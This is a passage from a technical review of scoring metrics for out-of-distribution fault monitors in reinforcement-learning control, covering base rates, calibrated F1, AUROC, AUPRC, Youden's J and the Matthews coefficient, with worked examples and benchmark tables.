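$$\phi_e = \frac{\sqrt{F}}{\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{F}}.$$

This is the point where the curve of precision against base rate bends most sharply. Below it, each percentage point off the base rate costs more than a point of precision. The level is 19% for monitor A and 3.9% for monitor B. It is a property of the curve's shape, however, and doesn't depend on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. A and B still have precisions of 0.81 and 0.96 at their respective levels, which many operators would be happy with. It is more useful to choose the lowest acceptable precision $P$ and solve for the base rate that produces it:

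$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{PF}{PF + T(1-P)}.$$

If at least half the alarms must be correct, monitor A needs a base rate of 5.3% or more, while B needs only 0.17%.

### F1 at a fixed reference rate

Researchers who want to compare results from different test sets can convert them all to one agreed base rate, $\pi_0$. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call the result calibrated F1. (The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2020, so later work often cites it under that year.) They multiply the false alarms by a weight that turns the test set's class ratio into the reference ratio:

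$$\mathrm{F1}_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}.$$

The invented monitor from the background section had 80 correct alarms, 45 false alarms and 20 misses at a base rate of 10%. For a reference base rate of 1%, the weight on false alarms is $99/9 = 11$ and calibrated F1 is $160/675 = 0.24$. For a reference base rate of 50%, the weight is $1/9$ and calibrated F1 is 0.86. With true positive rate $T$, false positive rate $F$ and reference base rate $\pi_0$, calibrated F1 is $2T/(1+T+r_0F)$, which is the ordinary F1 formula with the ratio of negatives to positives fixed at $r_0 = (1-\pi_0)/\pi_0$.

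The idea is slightly older than its name. Williams points to a 2012 comparison of object detectors by Hoiem and colleagues, which computed precision at one standard class ratio for all 20 kinds of object. Another earlier method repeatedly subsampled the test set and averaged the results. Siblini and colleagues compared subsampling with their formula on credit-card fraud data, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The two gave almost the same values, but the formula needed one calculation instead of 1,000 random draws.

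Calibrated F1 doesn't depend on the class mix that onset time, episode length and the number of clean runs happen to produce. Two laboratories that start their faults at different steps can therefore compare scores, as long as the monitor's two rates don't depend on the onset. The choice of reference rate can still change which monitor scores higher. Monitor A scores higher at reference rates above about 8.8%, and monitor B scores higher below that. Researchers should therefore fix the reference rate before seeing any results.

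Siblini and colleagues suggest different reference base rates for different purposes. They would use the historical average to track one system over time, and a rate both parties agree on in advance for a contract. To prepare for deployment, they would use the lowest rate anyone expects, which gives the worst case. They advise against defaulting to 50% when positives are rare. On four datasets with under 1% positives, scores calibrated to 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based scores, which removes the reason for using F1.

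*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used calibrated F1 to identify which topic each internal feature of a language model responds to. A sparse autoencoder had split the model's activity into many thousands of these features. Jørgensen and Hansen ran the model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and measured how well each feature's activity matched the tags users had given the posts. Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores for different tags were not comparable.

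A reference rate of 50% worked badly, so they adjusted it by hand and settled on 0.1%, judging the resulting labels by how well the features could steer the model's writing towards the topic. A feature that responds to every post with a given tag and to 1% of the others scores 0.17 at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.995 at 50%. They say the lower rate works better because users often leave out tags for secondary topics, so many apparent false positives are missing labels, and a strict penalty favours features that respond only to a post's main topic. This is a sensible use of the score, but 0.1% was a tuning parameter, not an estimate of how common any topic is.

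Jørgensen and Hansen also found that calibrated F1 is very noisy when there are few positives, and they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts. Changing the weights can't make up for having too few positives in the test set.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack, a base rate of 0.002%.

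| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 67% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

Missing 30% of attacks barely changes the share of correct alarms, while a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how effective an intrusion detector can be. He doubted that detectors could keep false alarms to one per 100,000 events while catching most attacks. He also believed a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms if about half were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

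When the detector raises no alarm, there is almost certainly no attack. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector is right in 99.998% of these cases, but any detector with a reasonable false-alarm rate would do about as well, even one that misses every attack.

A controller that acts ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, close to Axelsson's million. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, monitor B would raise an alarm on about 860 normal steps a day. Many of these would be consecutive, so an operator would see fewer separate interruptions. Even so, a false-alarm rate that looks tiny on a 500-step episode can be unworkable on a machine that runs all day.

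Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers are assumptions. He called for measuring the real frequencies or deriving them from a model of how intrusions arise.

### Estimating the base rate

For a machine with a service history, the simplest estimate of the base rate comes from its fault log. If faults begin at a rate of $\lambda$ per step and last $d$ steps on average, the share of OOD steps is about $\lambda d$ when faults are rare. The duration depends partly on the monitor, because an operator who stops the machine at the first alarm cuts the fault short. The estimate must also use the same unit as the test, because a fault that begins partway through an episode gives a lower base rate by step than by episode. Logs usually record faults that somebody noticed, so they can miss the silent failures that a monitor is meant to catch.

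A new machine may have no recorded faults. After 1,000 independent episodes without a fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty episodes is still about 0.3%, and the lower bound is zero. Engineers can use failure rates from similar machines to narrow the range, but it will probably still span a factor of ten or more.

The monitor's own alarms seem to offer another way. If it raises alarms on a share $q$ of all samples, then $q = \pi_d T + (1-\pi_d)F$, which gives

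$$\pi_d = \frac{q-F}{T-F}.$$

Suppose monitor A raises alarms on 5.85% of steps. With $T = 0.90$ and $F = 0.05$, the estimated base rate is 1%. If the false-alarm rate on this machine is really 5.5%, the base rate is 0.4%, and if it is 5.85%, there are no OOD steps. When faults are rare, this method requires a more accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate than most tests can provide, so checking a random sample of alarms by hand is safer.

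### Do the two rates carry over?

The conversion assumes that $T$ and $F$ are the same in deployment as in the test. Medicine makes the same assumption about sensitivity (the detection rate, $T$) and specificity ($1-F$). *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* says they don't change with the prevalence of a disease, provided that the settings and the people tested are similar.

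Converting precision to a new base rate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. It also gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 hospital patients with the infection and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Applying those rates at a prevalence of 10% gives a precision of 78%. In the general population, where cases are less clear-cut, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity 92%, so the precision at the same prevalence is only 50%.

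OOD benchmarks resemble the hospital study. They compare clean simulator runs with faults that an experimenter made strong enough to measure, and leave out many borderline cases. In the November study by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM's average AUROC on the four main faults was 0.917, but at the weakest of the five fault strengths it was 0.827. DEXTER's rose from 0.780 at the weakest strength to 0.962 at the strongest. Other kinds of fault were even harder to detect. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, no detector exceeded 0.65 when the fault changed the arm's response to particular actions. All the faults were simulated and began abruptly. The study included no compound faults or real wear, so its detection rates could be higher than a detector would achieve on a machine that degrades slowly.

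If a test reports the detection rate $T_k$ for each type and strength of fault, a reader can reweight the results for the faults expected in deployment:

$$T_d = \sum_k w_k T_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the expected share of OOD samples of type $k$. One invented monitor in the section on thresholds caught 98% of strong faults and 30% of weak ones, an average of 64% when both were equally common. If nine in ten faults are weak, its detection rate is 37%. With its false-alarm rate of 2% and a base rate of 1%, F1 falls from 0.35 to 0.22. A single pooled detection rate makes this correction impossible.

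The base rate and the severity of faults may also change together. Suppose wear increases the friction in a robot's joints, and steps count as OOD above some level of friction. Better maintenance lowers the base rate, but it also leaves more of the remaining OOD steps just above the cut-off, where they are hard to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the medical version of this, lowering the average of an underlying measurement so that fewer people had the disease. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Lower sensitivity reduces precision and higher specificity increases it, so a conversion that holds both rates fixed can overestimate or underestimate precision.

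When faults are rare, a change in the false-alarm rate $F$ is usually a greater danger to precision than a change in the detection rate $T$. Precision depends only on the base rate and $F/T$, so doubling $F$ lowers it as much as halving $T$. But a good monitor's $F$ is so small that it can easily grow tenfold. If monitor B raises alarms on 1% of clean steps in deployment instead of 0.1%, its precision at a base rate of 1% falls from 0.86 to 0.38. A new floor surface or an updated policy could plausibly cause those nine extra false alarms per thousand clean steps.

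Benchmarks rarely test whether a detector's false-alarm rate holds when conditions change, because their clean test runs come from the same simulator and policy as their calibration runs. Mittag and colleagues set most of their thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of clean steps, and on new clean episodes those detectors had average false-alarm rates between 4.7% and 5.1%. This shows that the calibration worked under unchanged conditions. Testers should also record clean runs across the permitted range of loads, surfaces and weather, and report the false-alarm rate for each condition.

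### How many clean episodes?

Even if conditions stay the same, a small test can say little about rare false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarm in 20 clean episodes, the number that the November study set aside for testing each policy. If the true false-alarm rate per episode is $F$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-F)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $F$ at which the chance drops to 5%. For $n$ episodes it is

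$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

or 13.9% for $n = 20$. If 1% of episodes in deployment contain a fault and the monitor catches 90% of them, its precision could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Its F1 could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.95. A paper that reports "no false alarms" on this evidence is compatible with a monitor whose alarms are nearly all false.

The table lists how many clean episodes a tester must run without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that precision reaches a given level. The calculation treats the 90% detection rate as known.

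| Share of episodes with a fault | For a precision of at least 50% | For a precision of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 269 |
| 1% | 329 | 2,965 |
| 0.1% | 3,324 | 29,926 |

If the monitor raises a single false alarm, the tester needs about 520 clean episodes instead of 329 to show a precision of 50% at a base rate of 1%. Clean episodes are easy to produce in a simulator and don't require any faults. On a physical robot, collecting thousands of them may be impractical, and the honest course is then to publish the upper bound.

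A rate measured over many steps can have the same problem. Brabec and colleagues point out that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 10,000 negatives rests on only ten false alarms. If these are independent, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. For monitor B at a base rate of 0.1%, precision could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.56. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each have a confidence interval, and the relative half-width of an interval is its half-width divided by the rate. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any base rate, the gap between the lowest and highest precision the two intervals allow is at most the larger relative half-width. Even an interval as narrow as $0.1\% \pm 0.05\%$ has a relative half-width of one half, so precision could be uncertain by as much as 50 percentage points.

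### Why the trained policy is the unit of replication

These bounds assume independent episodes, but episodes flown by the same policy may not be independent. A policy that hovers for a long time before landing will do so in most of its episodes, and a monitor that mistakes hovering for a fault will raise false alarms in most of them. For $n$ episodes in total, $m$ from each policy, with a correlation $\rho$ between the results of episodes from the same policy, the effective number of independent episodes is roughly

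$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Ten policies with 20 clean episodes each give 200 episodes. If the correlation between episodes from the same policy is only 0.1, the 200 episodes carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. When the monitor raises no false alarms, this increases the upper bound on the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 4.2%.

Mittag and colleagues counted each policy as one observation in their November study. They trained ten policies for each environment with the same recipe but different random seeds, and didn't replace any that performed poorly. Each policy had its own recordings, fitted detectors and thresholds, so it repeated the whole experiment. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled policies, rather than episodes or steps, 10,000 times.

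Their results show that a detector's scores can differ a good deal between policies. On LunarLander, the 95% interval for the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is 0.730 to 0.780, ten times as wide as its interval on Acrobot. The July benchmark from Mittag and colleagues used only one LunarLander policy, so more episodes would have made its scores more precise for that policy without showing how much they would change for another.

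Even if a monitor works well on all ten policies, the same bound with $n = 10$ allows for failure on up to 26% of policies trained in the same way. With a limited budget, a researcher who claims that a type of monitor works in general should therefore test more policies before adding episodes for each. An operator who will deploy one frozen policy with one fitted monitor instead needs hundreds or thousands of clean episodes from that pair.

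## Scores for classes of very different size

Restating F1 at another base rate corrects for the class mix, but a tester can also choose a different score. Some alternatives combine the monitor's performance at all thresholds into one number, and others describe it at a single threshold. Several don't change with the base rate, which makes them useful for comparing results from different test sets. For the same reason, they can't show how many of the alarms will be false on a machine that rarely fails.

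### AUROC

To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots the detection rate $T$ against the false-alarm rate $F$. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD sample scores higher than a random ID sample. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, shows why the base rate doesn't matter. Pick the score that a share $u$ of ID samples fall below, and let $G(u)$ be the share of OOD samples that fall below the same score. The curve is then

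$$T = 1 - G(1-F),$$

and $G$ depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, not on how many samples each class has.

The drawback is that AUROC averages over many thresholds nobody would use. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, give a formula that makes this clear. If an operator picked the share of samples that raise alarms at random, anywhere from 0 to 100%, the expected accuracy would be

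$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \pi(1-\pi)(2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1).$$

At a base rate of 1%, a perfect monitor scores only 0.51 on this measure, because the operator would set it to raise alarms on half of all samples on average.

Two more invented monitors, C and D, both have an AUROC of 0.95 but score OOD samples very differently. Monitor C scores nine in ten OOD samples higher than every ID sample and the rest like random ID samples. Monitor D scores every OOD sample like a random member of the highest-scoring tenth of ID samples.

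Monitor C can catch 90% of OOD samples with no false alarms. Monitor D's false-alarm rate is a tenth of its detection rate, so at a base rate of 1% only about one in eleven of its alarms is correct, even at its best threshold. But D is far better if the operator needs to catch nearly every OOD sample. It catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 9.9%, while C needs a false-alarm rate of 90% to do the same.

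### AUPRC

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. As Sameni notes, the curve always ends at a precision of $\pi$, because every sample raises an alarm at the lowest threshold. A monitor with no information has a precision of $\pi$ at every threshold, so its AUPRC is about $\pi$. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance when the classes are equal in size, but far better than chance when one sample in a thousand is OOD.

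| Base rate | AUROC, C and D | AUPRC, C | AUPRC, D | AUPRC with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

AUPRC is nearly the same for the two monitors when the classes are equal in size, but at a 1% base rate it makes C look excellent and D nearly useless. Those scores describe the monitors' alarms fairly, but they don't reflect D's ability to catch the last few OOD samples.

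AUPRC also has a floor above zero. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, a 2012 paper, points out that any monitor, however poor, gets part of the area "for free". The worst possible monitor ranks every ID sample above every OOD sample. Its precision at detection rate $T$ is $\pi T/(\pi T + 1 - \pi)$, and integrating this gives

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi).$$

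The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.45 at the 66.8% base rate of the before-and-after labels in *OOD-RL-Bench*, 0.31 at 50% and 0.005 at 1%. Faults that begin at different times have different base rates and so different minimums. If a tester averages AUPRC over them, the faults with the highest base rates can dominate the result.

A whole precision-recall curve can also be converted to another base rate, one point at a time. Williams tested this with a simple classifier on simulated data, using 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The predicted and measured curves agreed closely.

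### Does AUPRC suit rare positives better?

For years the standard advice was to prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead because people misread specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. A specificity of 95% sounds good even when there are a million negatives, where it means 50,000 false alarms. Siblini and colleagues also say that AUROC gives false alarms too little weight. It compares them with the many negatives, while precision compares them with the few true positives.

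McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. They show that the two scores can be written in nearly the same way. Let $t$ be the score of a random OOD sample, $F(t)$ the false-alarm rate with the threshold set at $t$, and $q(t)$ the share of all samples that would raise an alarm there. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

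Few samples raise alarms at a high threshold, so $q(t)$ is small and a false alarm there lowers AUPRC more than one at a low threshold. AUROC weights all false alarms equally.

Suppose a test set has 98 ID samples and two OOD samples, which rank 2nd and 10th by score. AUROC is 0.954, and average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is 0.35. If an improved monitor moves the 2nd-ranked OOD sample up to 1st, average precision rises to 0.60. If it moves the 10th-ranked one up to 9th, average precision rises only to 0.36. AUROC rises to 0.959 in both cases.

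McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, and for tasks such as early cancer screening, where missing a case does great harm. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked cases will get attention, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly trials. They also see nothing wrong with reporting both.

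Their strongest warning about AUPRC concerns test sets that pool groups with different base rates. If positives are rare enough in one group, and the model's probabilities for that group are accurate, the correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most will almost always be in the other group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, they repeatedly tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the best score. Selecting on AUPRC lowered AUROC in the 1% group, while selecting on AUROC raised it in both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew with the difference in base rates. A tester who pools an old robot that often fails with a new one that rarely does, and selects on AUPRC, could therefore pick a monitor that works better on the old robot and worse on the new one.

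The older claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced classes is also poorly sourced. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeat it. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only sources that don't make the claim.

One reply to the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high is that a score's size doesn't matter for comparing models, only which improvements it rewards. This is a good answer for a researcher choosing between detectors, but it doesn't help someone who reads "AUROC 0.95" and has to decide whether to install monitor D.

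Rarity also matters more than their conclusion suggests. If every false alarm takes the same effort to investigate, an operator has to raise the threshold as faults become rarer, until only the highest thresholds are usable. AUROC then gives most of its weight to thresholds that are too low to use. This doesn't apply to a machine where a missed fault does so much harm that investigating thousands of false alarms is worthwhile. For ordinary alarm monitoring, the older advice is therefore roughly right, though the reason given for it is incomplete.

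AUPRC gives that answer only if the tester computes it at a realistic base rate. Most tests of reinforcement learning monitors contain at least 50% OOD samples, and at that rate C and D differ by only 0.06. An AUPRC from such a test is a poor guide to performance when faults are rare.

The choice of score matters most when the classes are very unequal in size. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets using several scores. On the full collection, where most datasets were roughly balanced, even the two scores that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with under 1% positives, many pairs of scores had low correlations and often disagreed about the best model.

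### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull object to AUPRC for a different reason. They argue that taking the arithmetic mean of precision values makes no sense, because precision belongs on a harmonic scale, as in F1. Suppose an operator tosses a coin at each step to choose between monitor A, which catches 90% of OOD samples with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and monitor B, which catches 60% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The combined detection rate is 75%, halfway between the two. But at a base rate of 1%, the combined precision is 0.23, far below 0.51, the midpoint between A's 0.154 and B's 0.858. For the same reason, it is wrong to join points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines.

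Their repair rescales both axes so that a constant alarm has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at every base rate:

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{P-\pi}{(1-\pi)P}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{T-\pi}{(1-\pi)T}.$$

On a precision-recall-gain curve, it is valid to interpolate between points with a straight line, and all points with the same F1 lie on a straight line. The area under this curve is directly related to an average of F1, once F1 is rescaled in the same way as precision and recall. In tests on public datasets, Flach and Kull found that the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can easily favour a model with a lower expected F1.

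The repair doesn't remove the base rate, however. Williams rewrites the two gains using the detection and false-alarm rates. In the notation used here, precision gain is $1 - F/T$, which doesn't depend on the class ratio, but recall gain is

$$1 - \frac{1-T}{rT},$$

which approaches 1 as OOD samples become rarer. For monitor A, precision gain is 0.944 at every base rate, while recall gain rises from 0.889 at 50% to 0.999 at 1%. A's F1 falls from 0.923 to 0.263 over the same range, yet the average of its two gains rises from 0.92 to 0.97.

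Siblini and colleagues call the area under the precision-recall-gain curve "hardly usable" when classes are extremely unequal. For example, Monitor D's area is 0.90 at every base rate, including 1%, where ten in eleven of its alarms are false. Monitor C's area is 0.94 at a base rate of 50% and 0.999 at 1%. These areas rank the two monitors sensibly, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.999 doesn't show how different they are in use. Siblini and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on the base rate by computing recall gain at a fixed reference rate, as they do for calibrated F1.

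According to *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox with its own version of the score, the original software has not been maintained for many years and has several known faults.

### False alarms at 95% detection

OOD studies often report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester finds the highest threshold at which the monitor catches at least 95% of OOD samples, then measures the share of ID samples that exceed it. Lower is better, and a monitor that assigns scores at random gets about 95%. The result doesn't depend on the base rate. This rate can't be calculated for monitor A, because the only threshold with known results is one where the monitor catches 90% of OOD samples.

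The score is 50% for monitor C and 9.5% for D, which reverses their ranking by AUPRC. C does badly because a tenth of the OOD samples look just like ID samples to it, and it may miss only 5% of all OOD samples. It therefore has to catch half of that tenth, which means also flagging about half of the ID samples.

That makes the score very sensitive to labelling. If a tenth of the steps labelled OOD contain nothing unusual, such as those before a robot arm touches a heavy box, Monitor C could be perfect and its 50% false-alarm rate entirely due to the labels. A tester who suspects this should also report the false-alarm rate at 80% or 90% detection.

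An operator also couldn't set the threshold for 95% detection in advance, because finding it requires scores from the faults. In the November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues, thresholds set from clean data kept false alarms to about 5% of clean steps, but at 95% detection the detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 12.8% to 82.9%.

### Detections within a false-alarm budget

The reverse approach fixes the false-alarm rate and reports the share of OOD samples the monitor catches. This is closer to how people set up real monitors, since they can choose the threshold from clean data. Monitor A has a detection rate of 0.90 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This score is the same at every base rate, although a 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable at one base rate and too high at another.

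The common false-alarm budget of 5% is unusable when OOD samples are rare. If 1% of samples are OOD, a monitor that catches all of them at this false-alarm rate has a precision of only 17%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is at most 2%. On a controller that makes ten decisions a second, such a monitor falsely flags about 43,000 steps a day.

The next table uses the invented monitor from the section on F1 and the base rate. Its scores are normally distributed, and its AUROC is 0.98.

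| False-alarm budget | False alarms per clean 500-step episode | Detection rate | Precision at a 1% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The monitor with a detection rate of 0.91 at a 5% budget catches less than half of the OOD samples if the base rate is 0.1% and the operator wants most alarms to be correct.

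It is better to calculate the false-alarm budget from the expected base rate. The tester can put that rate and a target precision into the formula that recovers a false-alarm rate from a published precision. With a detection rate of 90% and a target precision of 50%, the budget is 0.9% when 1% of samples are OOD and 0.09% when 0.1% are. An operator who can handle a certain number of alarms per day can start from that number instead.

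### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

$$J = T - F.$$

Youden's $J$ is 0 for random alarms and for a constant alarm, and 1 for a perfect monitor. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of ID samples that raise no alarm, which equals $(J+1)/2$. The two scores therefore always rank monitors in the same order. At every base rate, monitor A has a $J$ of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925, while monitor B has a $J$ of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

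J doesn't depend on which class the tester calls positive. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) calls J informedness and interprets it as the probability of making an informed decision instead of guessing.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument for the score, though for a different task, that of choosing an automatic judge to measure how often language models break a rule. If a share $x$ of a model's responses break the rule, the judge flags a share $Tx + F(1-x)$. If the shares for two models differ by $\Delta x$, the measured difference is therefore $(T-F)\Delta x$, or $J\,\Delta x$, so a judge with a higher $J$ preserves more of the real difference. The same reasoning applies to an operator who uses a monitor's alarms to estimate how often faults occur, because calculating that estimate involves dividing by $T-F$.

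J works less well for someone who has to respond to each alarm. In one case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rule. A sensitive judge caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and a cautious judge caught 47 with 69 false alarms. J is higher for the sensitive judge (0.61 against 0.49), while F1 is higher for the cautious one (0.47 against 0.45). Collot and colleagues call the sensitive judge the correct choice, and it is correct for estimating how common violations are.

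The sensitive judge makes 16 more correct detections but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra detection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the operator weighs missed detections against false alarms, and each score has its own weighting built in. One more detection raises $T$ by as much as $r$ more false alarms raise $F$, so J increases as long as each extra detection brings fewer than $r$ extra false alarms, where $r$ is about 11 here. F1 increases only if each extra detection brings fewer than about three.

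At a base rate of 0.1%, J would still rise if a monitor caught one more OOD sample and raised 998 more false alarms. For the normal-distribution monitor, J is highest at a threshold of 1.5, where the monitor catches 93% of OOD samples and has a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. With a base rate of 0.1%, only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

J is a reasonable basis for setting an alarm only if a miss becomes more costly as faults become rarer. Nikolopoulos argues that this is often true of financial crises and major system failures, where the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to $1/\pi$. He proposes a score with an adjustable exchange rate,

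$$\frac{T}{\alpha F + 1 - \alpha},$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 according to how much false alarms matter. It doesn't change with the base rate, but the choice of $\alpha$ can decide the winner. Monitor A scores higher than B when $\alpha$ is below 0.91, and B scores higher above that.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the alarms, with each coded as 0 or 1. Using TN for the number of correct silences, it is

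$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}\cdot\mathrm{TN} - \mathrm{FP}\cdot\mathrm{FN}}{\sqrt{(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP})(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN})(\mathrm{TN}+\mathrm{FP})(\mathrm{TN}+\mathrm{FN})}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random alarms score 0. If a monitor always raises an alarm, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which testers usually count as 0.

The main argument for the Matthews coefficient, which Li describes, is that it uses all four outcomes. Some supporters want it to be the standard score in every scientific field. It is high only when the monitor catches most OOD samples, stays silent on most ID samples, and is usually right both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. It also avoids two problems with F1. The invented monitor from the background section has an F1 of 0.71 or 0.96, depending on which class the tester calls positive, but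 its Matthews coefficient is 0.68 either way. A constant alarm also can't get a high Matthews coefficient just because most of the test set is OOD.

The coefficient still depends on the base rate. If $q = \pi T + (1-\pi)F$ is the share of all samples that raise an alarm, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (T-F)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

This is J multiplied by a factor that depends on the class mix. The factor is 1 when the share of alarms equals the base rate, and it shrinks when false alarms greatly outnumber OOD samples.

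| Base rate | Matthews, A | Matthews, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

The Matthews coefficient and F1 behave similarly here, and the ranking of monitors A and B reverses at a base rate of around 10% on both. At low base rates, monitor A's coefficient falls more slowly than its F1, because the coefficient is roughly proportional to the square root of the base rate, while F1 is proportional to the base rate. Monitor B's coefficient rises at first as OOD samples become rarer, because the monitor raises fewer alarms than there are OOD samples when the classes are the same size.

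Li objects that the coefficient penalises a model for low precision, which depends partly on the data. He also finds it conservative. In a set of ten samples with four positives, a model that misses two positives and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 80% but a coefficient of 0.61. This second objection is weaker, because missing half the positives is a serious failure.

Nikolopoulos objects that, as events become rarer, maximising the Matthews coefficient pushes the threshold so high that the alarm almost never goes off. But he concedes that the threshold should rise if the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays fixed. The Matthews coefficient is a slightly safer choice than F1 for someone who wants a single number at a realistic base rate, but they still need to report that base rate.

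### Detector rankings in the two 2026 studies

For *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues averaged each score over nine faults on LunarLander. They compared faulty and clean episodes at matched times, so the classes are equal in size and AUPRC has a chance level of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.851 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.847 | 38.4% |
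| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.743 | 60.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.740 | 64.2% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.717 | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.675 | 74.3% |
| Lyapunov exponents | 0.539 | 0.530 | 74.2% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.556 | 80.6% |

PEDM leads on all three scores, but even with an AUROC of 0.874, its false-alarm rate is 37.8% at 95% detection. If 1% of steps were OOD, that would mean about 39 false alarms for each correct one. PEDM's lead over time-series features is 0.035 on AUROC but only 0.004 on AUPRC, so the two are nearly tied if the steps with the highest anomaly scores matter most.

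The false-alarm rate varies widely between faults, which the averages don't show. At 95% detection, PEDM's rate was 0.8% on its easiest fault and 87.6% on its hardest. The rate for time-series features ranged from 0% to 94.5%.

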